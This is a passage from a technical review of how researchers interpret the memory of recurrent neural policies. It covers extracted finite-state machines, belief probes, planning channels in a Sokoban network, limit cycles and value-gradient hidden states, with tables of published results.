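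The fixed points were much more consistent. In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. There are eight possible combinations of values, and the networks had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between the corners, and from them the state moved to one corner or another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures.

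In the task of adding up whichever of two signals was cued, all the architectures stored the total along an approximate line of fixed points. The plain tanh and ReLU networks used one direction for this, while the gated networks spread it over many. All of them can therefore be described as adding up the cued signal and holding the total, but only the plain networks can be described as holding it in one direction.

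This universality has limits. The comparison only works between networks with the same number of fixed points, so for the three-channel task Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the fewer than 10% with a different number. Turner and colleagues found much more variety, and suggest this was because they chose different tasks and tested unfamiliar inputs. Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks performed two of the same tasks without the usual fixed points, so the task alone does not require them. The shared dynamics come from both the task and the biases of ordinary training, and an interpreter still has to check for them in each new clone.

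### What stays the same across codes

Weights and the meanings of individual units vary the most between networks. The directions and geometry of hidden states can also differ, even between networks that do the same task equally well. The arrangement of fixed points is often the same, but it can differ too. Two policies that behave identically always share something more abstract, even if their internal codes differ.

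Two histories belong to the same group if the policy gives the same action probabilities after both, and continues to do so whenever the same further inputs follow both. These groups, and the rule for which group each new input leads to, describe the policy's memory without referring to its hidden state. The count, the log-odds, the probability and the two counters can all implement the same groups. This grouping resembles Li and colleagues' compatible histories, but it is based on what the clone does, including on histories the expert would never produce.

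In practice, the comparison has to allow for small differences in probability. The one-unit counter gives a left turn a slightly higher probability after three left flashes than after two left and one right. An exact comparison puts these two sequences in different groups, while one based on the more likely turn puts them together. Clones that agree only on the demonstrations may also have different groups elsewhere. For example, after five left flashes, the clone with the rounded probability is in a group that it can never leave.

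A description by groups omits any information that the policy stores but never uses. An experimenter also can't use it to work out how to change the memory. To turn a remembered majority of left flashes into a majority of right ones, the experimenter would have to reverse the sign of the count in one clone, replace 0.8 with 0.2 in another, and swap two numbers in a third.

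## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

If a policy's histories fall into finitely many groups, a table can represent its whole memory. This table, called a *finite-state machine*, lists the memory states and gives the next state for each combination of state and observation. In a *Moore machine*, each state also has one action.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the usual way of extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks to Giles and colleagues, who in 1991 clustered a network's hidden states and treated each cluster as one state of a machine. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that some finite-state machine recognises) must organise its states to correspond to that machine. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and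 Greydanus, 2018) extended the idea from networks that classify strings to policies, including those trained by behaviour cloning.

### The method step by step

1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states, along with the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train an *autoencoder* on the hidden states. This is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, called the bottleneck, and then reconstructs the input from them. Each number in this bottleneck has to be −1, 0 or 1. Train a second autoencoder on the observation features.
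3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that the hidden state passes through the bottleneck on its way to the next step.
4. If the policy now performs worse, fine-tune it to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the discretised policy and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code, and which action the policy takes. These records form the machine's table.
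6. Minimise the machine by merging states that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

If $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, the inserted autoencoder replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$D(\mathrm{round}(E(h))).$$

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block gradients, so backpropagation treats it as if it passed its input through unchanged. The encoder's last layer uses $1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, which is flat around zero and so makes the middle value easier to produce than plain tanh does.

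A bottleneck with $B$ units has $3^B$ possible codes, but only those that occur in the recorded runs become states. Fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, with the original network as the expert. Koul and colleagues found that matching the network's full action probabilities was much more stable than matching only the action it chose.

### The corridor as a machine

Suppose the bottleneck of a corridor clone assigns a different code to each sequence of flashes. It then has one code before the first flash, two after it, four after the second and eight after the third. The blank corridor leaves the code unchanged. These 15 codes, plus one state for each of the two turns, give a machine with 17 states. The task has only four observations, so they do not need a second autoencoder.

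Strict minimisation merges two states only if they have the same action, can receive the same observations next, and lead to equivalent states after each of those observations. This leaves ten states, all easy to name: no flash yet, one left, one right, two left, one of each, two right, left majority, right majority, turning left and turning right.

But the table has gaps, because no recorded run contains a fourth flash or a junction straight after the first flash. Koul and colleagues cite a 1959 minimisation algorithm that can fill such gaps in whatever way lets more states merge. The smallest machine that fits the corridor records has only five states. Two are the turns, and the table gives the other three, in which the walker moves forward.

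| State | After a left flash | After a blank | After a right flash | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B | turn left |
| B | B | B | C | turn left |
| C | C | C | C | turn right |

The machine counts right flashes and stops counting at two. If fewer than two of the three flashes are on the right, most are on the left, so every turn is correct. But the machine is in state A both before the first flash and after three left flashes. Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have the same effect in every state, so here a left flash and a blank stretch of corridor would become the same observation. A machine that counts only left flashes has just as few states.

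Minimisation fills the gaps, so the machine also predicts what the clone will do in new runs. After three left flashes and two right ones, for example, this machine turns right, but the clone might turn left.

### Clones with a known machine

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on clones for which they knew the correct machine. In their Mode Counter tasks, the environment is always in one of four modes, and the correct action is the one that matches the mode. The policy cannot see the mode but receives a number between 0 and 1 at every step. On informative steps, the mode determines which quarter of the range the number comes from. On all other steps the number is random. There are three versions:

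- **Amnesia:** the mode lasts one step and every observation is informative, so the policy needs no memory.
- **Blind:** no observation is informative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the policy has to count steps.
- **Tracker:** only the first observation in each mode is informative. The policy has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted, so that it knows when the next informative observation arrives.

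The clones were GRUs with eight hidden units, trained to imitate the optimal policy, and all reached 100% accuracy on the imitation data. Koul and colleagues then tried bottlenecks of four or eight units for the memory and for the observations, giving four combinations per task.

| Task | States before minimisation | States after | States in the true machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia, all four combinations | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
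| Blind, all four combinations | 12–13 | 10 | 10 |
| Tracker, three combinations | 23, 85 and 91 | 10 | 10 |
| Tracker, smallest bottlenecks | 58 | 50 | 10 |

The range for Blind leaves out a published figure of 5, which must be a misprint because minimisation cannot add states.

The method recovered the true machine in 11 of 12 cases. The machines also show how each clone uses its memory. The machine for Blind has a single observation symbol, so its behaviour cannot depend on the input. In the machine for Amnesia, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state is, so earlier observations don't affect its behaviour.

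In the one failure, the discretised policy was still 98% accurate, but its machine had five times as many states as it needed. Inserting either autoencoder alone preserved perfect performance, so the failure came from their combined error. Something similar happened with a GRU trained to accept strings with even numbers of both zeros and ones, a task that needs four states. With eight bottleneck units, accuracy was 96% and the minimised machine had 115 states. With 16 units, the machine was larger before minimisation, at 316 states, but it was perfectly accurate and shrank to the correct four. A slightly inaccurate machine can therefore be much harder to read than an exact one.

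These results show that people can interpret the hidden states of some recurrent clones. However, the tasks were small, and the researchers had designed them around a few discrete modes.

### Atari policies

Koul and colleagues also applied the method to six Atari games, using GRUs with 32 units. These policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody knew the correct machines in advance. The table gives the bottleneck sizes that scored best in each game. Where several tied, it gives the sizes that produced the smallest machine.

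| Game | Score of network | Score of machine | States before | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy is *open-loop*, meaning its actions depend only on the time step. It plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. This was not obvious from watching it play. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory.

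Breakout shows how discretisation can lose a rare but important event. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The discretised policy never presses it, so the game times out. The autoencoders reconstructed this situation poorly because it seldom occurred in the recorded runs.

Koul and colleagues did not work out what the remaining states and observations meant. This was difficult even for the three states of Pong.

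### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, report that they struggled to learn anything deeper from the minimal machines. Minimisation preserves the actions, regardless of what the states mean to people. In the Pong machine, the frames that lead into a single state show situations that a person would call different. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covers both the start of the game, when the maze is full of rewards, and the end, when few are left.

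One approach starts with the machine before minimisation and simplifies only its diagram. For example, a chain of states without branches becomes a single arrow, and parallel arrows between two states become one. The states that remain are the *decision points*, from which different observations lead to different next states.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimal machine |
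|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, smaller bottlenecks | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong, larger bottlenecks | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander, smaller bottlenecks | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |
| Lunar Lander, larger bottlenecks | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

The first Pong machine has 383 states and no decision points, so it plays one fixed sequence. Its minimal version has three states, all of them decision points. Minimisation has made a policy that doesn't depend on the screen look like one that does. The machine has 369 observation codes, so almost every moment of the game has its own, and the algorithm can discard the position in the sequence and use the code to determine the next action. Koul and colleagues' earlier conclusion that Pong needs no memory may have arisen the same way, since their machine had 373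 states and 372 observation codes.

### Branches without a purpose

The second Pong policy does branch on its observations, entering one of three loops at the start of each round. To find out what determines the loop, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of frames that led to different loops, calculating how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the frames' observation codes. The resulting attention map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles.

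The policy had learned separate loops for odd and even rounds, which start with the ball in very slightly different places. The two frames were almost identical, but anyone who knows Pong would wrongly conclude that the policy was following the ball to hit it.

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the branch was useful, with a method they call *functional pruning*. They removed the least-used branch at a decision point and sent the policy down the most-used one instead. If the score did not drop by more than a set threshold, they left the branch out and moved on to the next. In Pong, a single loop was enough for a perfect score.

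In all seven Atari games studied, pruning also left no decision points and lowered no scores, so every policy could play without input from the screen. Policies trained with a different algorithm gave the same result.

Pruning changes the policy, so this does not prove that the original ignored its observations. The Pong policy did choose its loop by the ball's position. Danesh and colleagues compare it to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature determines the route but not whether the driver arrives. An attention map can correctly identify what a policy responds to and still mislead readers about why it responds.

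The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could work. Most tasks for which people need clones are not deterministic.

### Tasks that vary from run to run

In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole from a different starting position each time, but the pruned machine is still easy to read. It pushes left in one state until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then switches to a state that pushes right. In that second state, the pole's angle matters too. The machine for Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself up, is similar and alternates between two directions of torque to build momentum.

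The Lunar Lander policy, which fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, is much harder to summarise. Over 90% of its decision points survived pruning, so the observations clearly matter. Danesh and colleagues could explain individual decisions. At the first decision point, for example, the choice of thruster depends mainly on the craft's horizontal and vertical velocity. But they could not concisely describe the whole machine, which has more than 1,300 states.

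The minimal version with 19 states doesn't solve the problem, because it also lands less well. It scored 147, compared with 205 before minimisation, possibly because new landings use table entries that were missing and that the algorithm filled arbitrarily.

When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, different runs passed through largely different states. They suggest that the discretisation may be inadequate, or that the policies store many fixed sequences and follow whichever best matches the current situation. In the second case, a large machine would accurately describe the policy.

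### Does the network work like its machine?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the more basic objection that researchers treat the extracted machine as equivalent to the original agent, when the agent only acts as if it were following the machine and works differently inside. This is true of the original network, whose hidden state is continuous, but less so of the discretised network, which does pass its memory through the codes. Minimisation then merges codes that the discretised network keeps separate.

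In some networks, something close to a finite-state machine forms during training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on strings of up to ten zeros and ones to report whether each string contained an odd number of ones. At first, each string produced its own hidden state. Later, many of these states merged, and the network suddenly became accurate on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000.

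In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states required the same outputs after every possible continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the network's smoothness. If two nearby states need the same outputs, moving them closer together can reduce the loss. The effect is weak for short strings and does not affect states that never come close to each other, so many redundant states remain. Minimising the machine reduced it to the two states the task requires.

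This explains why extracted machines are usually larger than necessary and suggests that the extra states often have no function. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that a finite-state machine may not fully describe networks that handle more complex or continuous data.

### Choosing the number of states

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that extraction is restricted to small networks because it relies on discretisation methods that scale exponentially with the size of the hidden state. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of memory states in advance. They train a second network to imitate the recurrent policy's actions while carrying only one of, say, three states from step to step. Unlike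 Koul and colleagues' machines, theirs can choose the next state at random.

A three-state machine often scored nearly as well as the recurrent policy. In a pursuit problem with 314,000 environment states, the machine scored 0.84 and the recurrent policy 0.85. Because the machine is finite and the environment's probabilities are known, a program can calculate the machine's score exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs.

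That makes the machine easy to verify but hard to read. The pursuit problem has 158,000 different observations, so a complete table for three memory states has 474,000 rows. The number of memory states is a poor guide to the length of an explanation unless someone has grouped the observations meaningfully.

Small machines also lose accuracy when one policy has to handle many environments. In a task with 7,056 variations, the gap between the recurrent policy and its machine widened as the policy improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues gave the imitating network a continuous memory, so the machine's limited memory had caused it.

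Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, build a finite-state machine from robot demonstrations with continuous observations and actions. They cluster the camera features into symbols and use a recurrent network to group histories into the stages of a task. In one task, the machine returns to an earlier stage to retry a failed insertion. The machine describes the stage of the task but supplies only a rough action, which a second network, trained by behaviour cloning, corrects. GPT names the stages, using labels such as "Hold", from representative examples of each cluster. A person would still have to check that each name fits the rest of its cluster.

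### Exact machines with different states

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted finite-state machines from clones and proved that the machines behave exactly like the expert. The expert is a program that does arithmetic on a grid. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The clone learns from these readings and actions without seeing the program's internal state. Clones trained on 25 demonstrations of adding binary numbers of up to three digits could add numbers with 5,000 digits.

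To extract a machine, Papazov and colleagues used clones with a simple update, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that depends on the symbol. They grouped hidden states that lay close together, then merged groups until each group had only one successor for each symbol. If this led to a contradiction, they halved the distance threshold for grouping and started again. The machine for binary addition had 23 states, or 22 after minimisation, while the expert has 11. A different kind of clone, trained to make its transitions almost deterministic, gave a machine with 17 states.

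All three machines take the same actions on every valid addition. They can differ in size because some combinations of state and symbol never occur in a valid addition. Papazov and colleagues' minimisation does not use these unused combinations to merge more states.

Papazov and colleagues prove that the machines match the expert by following the stages of the addition algorithm and showing that machine and expert match at each one. Tests alone could not have established this. They constructed a 14-state machine that reproduces every expert run with numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that, for machines that can write on an unlimited grid, no general method can calculate how long the test inputs would have to be.

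The proofs apply to the extracted machines, and they extend to the clone itself only if we assume that further runs would never change the extracted machine. For binary addition, the machine stopped changing after the fourth of 100 recorded runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

Because the researchers knew the expert's algorithm, they could say what each state was for. In the 22-state machine, most states belong to a single stage, such as carrying a one to the next column. The smaller, 17-state machine is provably correct, but one of its states is used for scanning towards the plus sign, scanning the second number, and starting to move a one to the running total, so no single name fits it. The next symbol on the grid determines what the machine does in that state.

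## Decoding hidden states and changing them

An extracted machine replaces the hidden state with a list of discrete memories. We can instead leave the network as it is and examine its hidden state with probes and interventions. Most of this work has studied policies trained by reinforcement learning, so we have to ask whether each result would also hold for a clone.

### Beliefs

In 2022, Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks come to store the belief when nobody trains them to. They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward that each action would lead to. They trained five kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs and LSTMs, in environments whose probabilities they knew, so that they could calculate or approximate the correct belief at every step. During training they repeatedly estimated the *mutual information* between the hidden state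 $h$ and the belief $b$. When the belief takes discrete values, this is

$$I(h; b) = H(b) - H(b \mid h),$$

the number of bits that the hidden state reveals about the belief.

One environment was the T-maze with a single reliable sign and a 50-step corridor. An agent that remembers the sign and counts its steps knows the state exactly. There are 102 equally likely states, so the belief has an entropy of $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The hidden states of the best networks carried about 6.5 bits of information about the belief. Information and reward rose together during training, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Results were similar when moves sometimes went in a random direction, and in a task where the agent climbs a mountain knowing only its approximate altitude.

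Most of those bits describe position rather than the sign. The 102 states are 51 positions for each of two goals, so position accounts for 5.67 bits and the goal for only 1. A network that counted its steps perfectly but stored nothing about the sign would still be above the 5-bit threshold, and would turn the wrong way half the time. Q-learning encourages a network to count steps because the reward is discounted by 2% for each step of delay, so the right estimate depends on the distance to the goal. A clone that walks forward until it observes the junction doesn't need to count, so we should expect clones to store less of the belief than these networks did.

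Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and never affected the reward. During training, the hidden state came to hold less information about these variables and more about the maze. But with four irrelevant variables, a GRU's hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal, so two versions of a network that act equally well can differ in what they store.

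Reversibly recoding the hidden state does not change its mutual information with the belief, so a high value does not mean the belief is easy to read. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies transformers that play games of chance, gives a reason to expect a linear probe to work. Under a fixed policy, the probability of any event in the next few steps is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so a network that predicts such events from a stored belief needs only linear operations. A linear probe for the belief would still be inaccurate on the corridor counter, which stores the log-odds instead of the probability.

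A memory can also identify the state without storing correct probabilities. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* constructs a linear memory with one entry per state, in which the largest entry almost always marks the true state if the state changes nearly deterministically. This proves that such a memory can identify the state, but not that training produces one. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids decoding by making a recurrent network output an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, which the policy uses to act. The network learns how to compute both, so someone would still have to check that the uncertainty measure is larger when the agent knows less.

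Lambrechts and colleagues measured hidden states but did not alter them, so their results do not show that the policies used the beliefs. Researchers have gone much further with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network, called DRC, is a convolutional version of an LSTM that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its hidden state has 96 *channels*, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel has one number per square of the board. The network updates each layer three times before every move. It was trained with reinforcement learning and has no built-in planning procedure, but it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

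Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network plans. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe had just 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the same square of the board. Adding the layer's numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

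The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start, its decoded plan predicted its later actions more accurately.

They then changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Every probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and the intervention adds this vector to the cell state $g$ at a chosen square:

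$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Bush and colleagues added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by taking the long route.

| Change | Vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | from the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent takes the long route | random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
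| Agent pushes a box the long way | from the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan also switched to the long route, including squares that nobody had altered.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on their own DRC network, using difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones and trying to change single moves. The table compares how well each probe predicted (F1 score, where 100 is perfect) with how often an intervention based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the last column, an intervention counts as a success if any of the possible alternatives worked.

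| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intended change | Any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box to move | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target to fill | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but interventions based on either have little effect. Only the box directions are both easy to decode and clearly used by the network. Part of the gap between 49% and 83% arises because the network resists pushes that would leave a box stuck. The agent-direction probes worked much better for Bush and colleagues, who changed several squares at once and used levels with a readily available alternative route.

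### Reading single channels

A probe combines many numbers, some of which may correlate with the plan without being part of it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by eye instead of using probes, and found that many represent a single direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box right from that square.

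| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups make up 59 *path channels*. To test whether these carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers set the channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current image. This removes information carried over from earlier but keeps what the network can immediately recompute. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Resetting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels reset does not fully explain the difference.

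Changing a next-action channel made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in about 99% of cases. Changing the box channels worked in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for the earlier box probe. Changing the agent channels worked in 53% of cases, up from 21% with the earlier probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues attribute the remaining failures with the agent channels to moments when the agent is pushing a box, because these channels have no influence then.

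The labels are approximate, so one such as "box right" describes the main pattern in a channel but not everything it does. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from 17 features, such as the positions of the boxes and the future moves. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.66 for box channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the features are yes-or-no facts, while the channels vary continuously.

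### How the network builds a plan

Once the channels had names, the researchers could read the weights between them. Imagine a row of squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The box has to move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network constructs this plan as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the image activate the "right" channel next to the objects, here at square 2 (the box) and square 5 (just before the target).
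2. Weights from the "right" channel to itself spread this activity one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target, to squares 3 and 4. The two pieces now meet.
3. Negative contributions at the target and the box stop the path from growing beyond them.

Other weights spread activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. These weights are weaker, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

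A wall on square 4 produces negative activity, and the same weights that extended the path carry this activity back along it. The path fades from its blocked end, and an alternative can take over. To test this account, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive in one large level. The network then planned a path straight through the wall. In a larger test, the same change stopped a path from fading in 85% of cases for channels that hold plans 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 49% for those that hold the next ten steps. Negative values in the short-term channels also make two directions that are active on the same square suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the weights responsible, both plans stayed active.

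The long-term channels do not compete in this way. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed. The move then enters the short-term channel.

This account predicts that the network will sometimes depart from its usual behaviour. The network usually takes the shortest route, but according to the account it has no measure of length, and short routes win because their two ends meet sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already partly filled in, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, but when they left three squares missing from that route, it chose the shorter one.

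The account also suggested a way to make the network solve larger levels. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, where activity died out before the ends of a path could meet. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25.

Researchers still disagree about whether to call this process search, though they disagree less about what the weights do. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign that the network calculates a value for each plan and picks the best, but they had little confidence in this negative result. The later study argues that a path's activity is a kind of value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activity.

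Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through, and moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. But the main findings held in four more networks trained from different random starts. An automatic labelling method found short-term and long-term channels in all four, as well as the weights that extend paths. Most also showed the competition between directions.

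### Why Sokoban is a favourable case

These studies show that some recurrent policies can be interpreted. The path channels are decodable, the policy uses them, and the account built on them predicts behaviour in new situations. Someone who knows the game can follow that account. But three features of this case either made interpretation easier or make the case a poor guide to cloned policies under partial observability.

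The hidden state has the same layout as the board. On a 10 × 10 board, its 96 channels contain 9,600 numbers, but the architecture ties each number to a square, which leaves 96 channels to interpret instead of 9,600 separate numbers. An ordinary GRU's hidden state has no such layout, and neither does a patient's medical file.

The DRC network also sees the whole board. By the measure of minimal memory described earlier, a clone of an expert whose moves depend only on the visible board would not need to remember anything. The DRC network still depends on its memory because information travels only one square per update, so it cannot complete a long plan before a single move and has to carry the unfinished plan forward. It walks in circles at the start of some levels, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. In a partially observable task, the hidden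 state may contain both unfinished calculations and facts that are no longer visible, and an investigator would have to separate them.

Finally, the network learned from rewards for solving puzzles, which favour any internal process that solves them. Under cloning, training would instead favour whatever predicts the next recorded action, including the shortcuts discussed earlier. None of these studies trained the same network on an expert's moves to see whether path channels would still form.

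### Loops in the joint system

Two studies from 2026 describe recurrent policies more coarsely, without identifying what individual channels contain. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy and its environment as one system with the joint state $(s_t, h_t)$. The agents either searched for a goal in an unfamiliar maze, seeing only the nine squares around them, or played simple video games. Each agent attempted the same maze or level many times in a row. The environment restarted after every attempt, but the hidden state carried over, so the agent could use what it had learned.

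After a few attempts the agent settled on a route, and its hidden state began to trace the same closed path on each attempt. A closed path that attracts nearby states is called a *limit cycle*. To check for attraction, the researchers ran pairs of copies that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured the distance $\delta$ between their joint states over $K = 1{,}000$ steps:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

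A negative $\lambda$ means that the copies came back together. $\lambda$ was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for untrained ones. This held for GRUs and Mamba models, and for two very different training methods.

The task encourages loops because every attempt starts from the same place. Similar routes had loops in similar places in the hidden state. The researchers identified the directions of the hidden state that best matched the differences between routes, then gave an agent a hidden state with these directions set to their values for a known good route and everything else random. The agent typically settled on that route in about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised these directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. The policy therefore uses these directions to store which route it is following.

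This explains why such policies recover from disturbances and shows where to look for the chosen route. It doesn't explain why the agent turns at a particular square or how it found the route, which the researchers leave to future work. It also fits the corridor task poorly. The prize changes sides from run to run, so there is no single route to settle into. A clone that stores an exact count also has to preserve differences between states, so a disturbance that adds 0.1 to the count is still there 1,000 blank steps later, which gives a $\lambda$ of about zero.

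### Value gradients

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, ask which part of the belief an action depends on. They consider continuous control, such as choosing the forces on a robot's joints. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest total cost achievable from state $x$. Its gradient $\nabla V(x)$ gives the change in this cost when the state shifts slightly in each direction. If the action $u$ enters the equations of motion through a matrix $g(x)$ and costs $\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top R u$, the best action is

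$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \nabla V(x).$$

For example, let a cart's velocity equal the action, and let the cost at each moment be $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2$. Then $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the gradient is $x$, and the best action is $-x$. If the cart's position is uncertain, then under the usual assumptions of linear motion and Gaussian noise, the best action is minus the estimated position. The belief also includes the uncertainty of that estimate, but the best action doesn't depend on that uncertainty. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state stores the gradient instead of the full belief. They show that state-space models such as Mamba-2, unlike GRUs and LSTMs, update their states by an equation of the same form as the one that governs the gradient along an optimal path.

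In the cart example the gradient equals the position, so probing cannot show which of the two a network stores. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear system, a simplified model of a nerve cell that the policy has to bring to rest while observing only its voltage. A linear function of the true state predicted the gradient with an $R^2$ of 0.870. A probe of a hidden state that only tracked the true state should do no better. The table shows how far above or below this limit the hidden-state probes scored, with the limit recalculated for the states each policy visited.

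| Network | Trained on reward only | Also trained to match the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| Minimal GRU | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| Minimal LSTM | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU (a linear recurrent network) | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 (the state-space layer in Mamba) | +0.049 | +0.060 |

When the networks were trained on reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the limit. The other networks' hidden states gave no clear evidence of gradient information beyond what the state supplies. Adding a loss that pushed the hidden state towards a second network's estimate of the gradient raised every network's score, although the LRU's gain was within its variation between runs. The loss also improved the performance of simulated humanoid robots. These results support the theory more as a way to shape hidden states than as a description of what ordinary training puts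 in them.

This account is harder still to apply to a clone, because cloning uses no reward. Unless someone first infers the expert's goals, there is no value function whose gradient can be compared with the hidden state. The account also applies only to a state that can change by small amounts, which rules out the side of the prize in the corridor.

### Steering a clone without reading it

The only behaviour-cloned policies in these studies are transformers. Lee (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, alters their internal vectors to make simulated robots more reliable when sensors are noisy. Lee calls these vectors hidden states, but they belong to one layer at one step, and the policy does not carry them forward as memory. Instead, it receives the last ten observations.

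Lee replayed the expert's demonstrations through a trained clone and recorded a vector of 512 numbers at each step. On the Square task, 29 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among about 27,000 vectors. These directions differed between regions, so Lee trained a reversible nonlinear map $\Phi$ to new coordinates that can follow the curvature. Let $a_i$ be the variance of coordinate $i$ over the expert's data. During a rollout, the method multiplies each coordinate by

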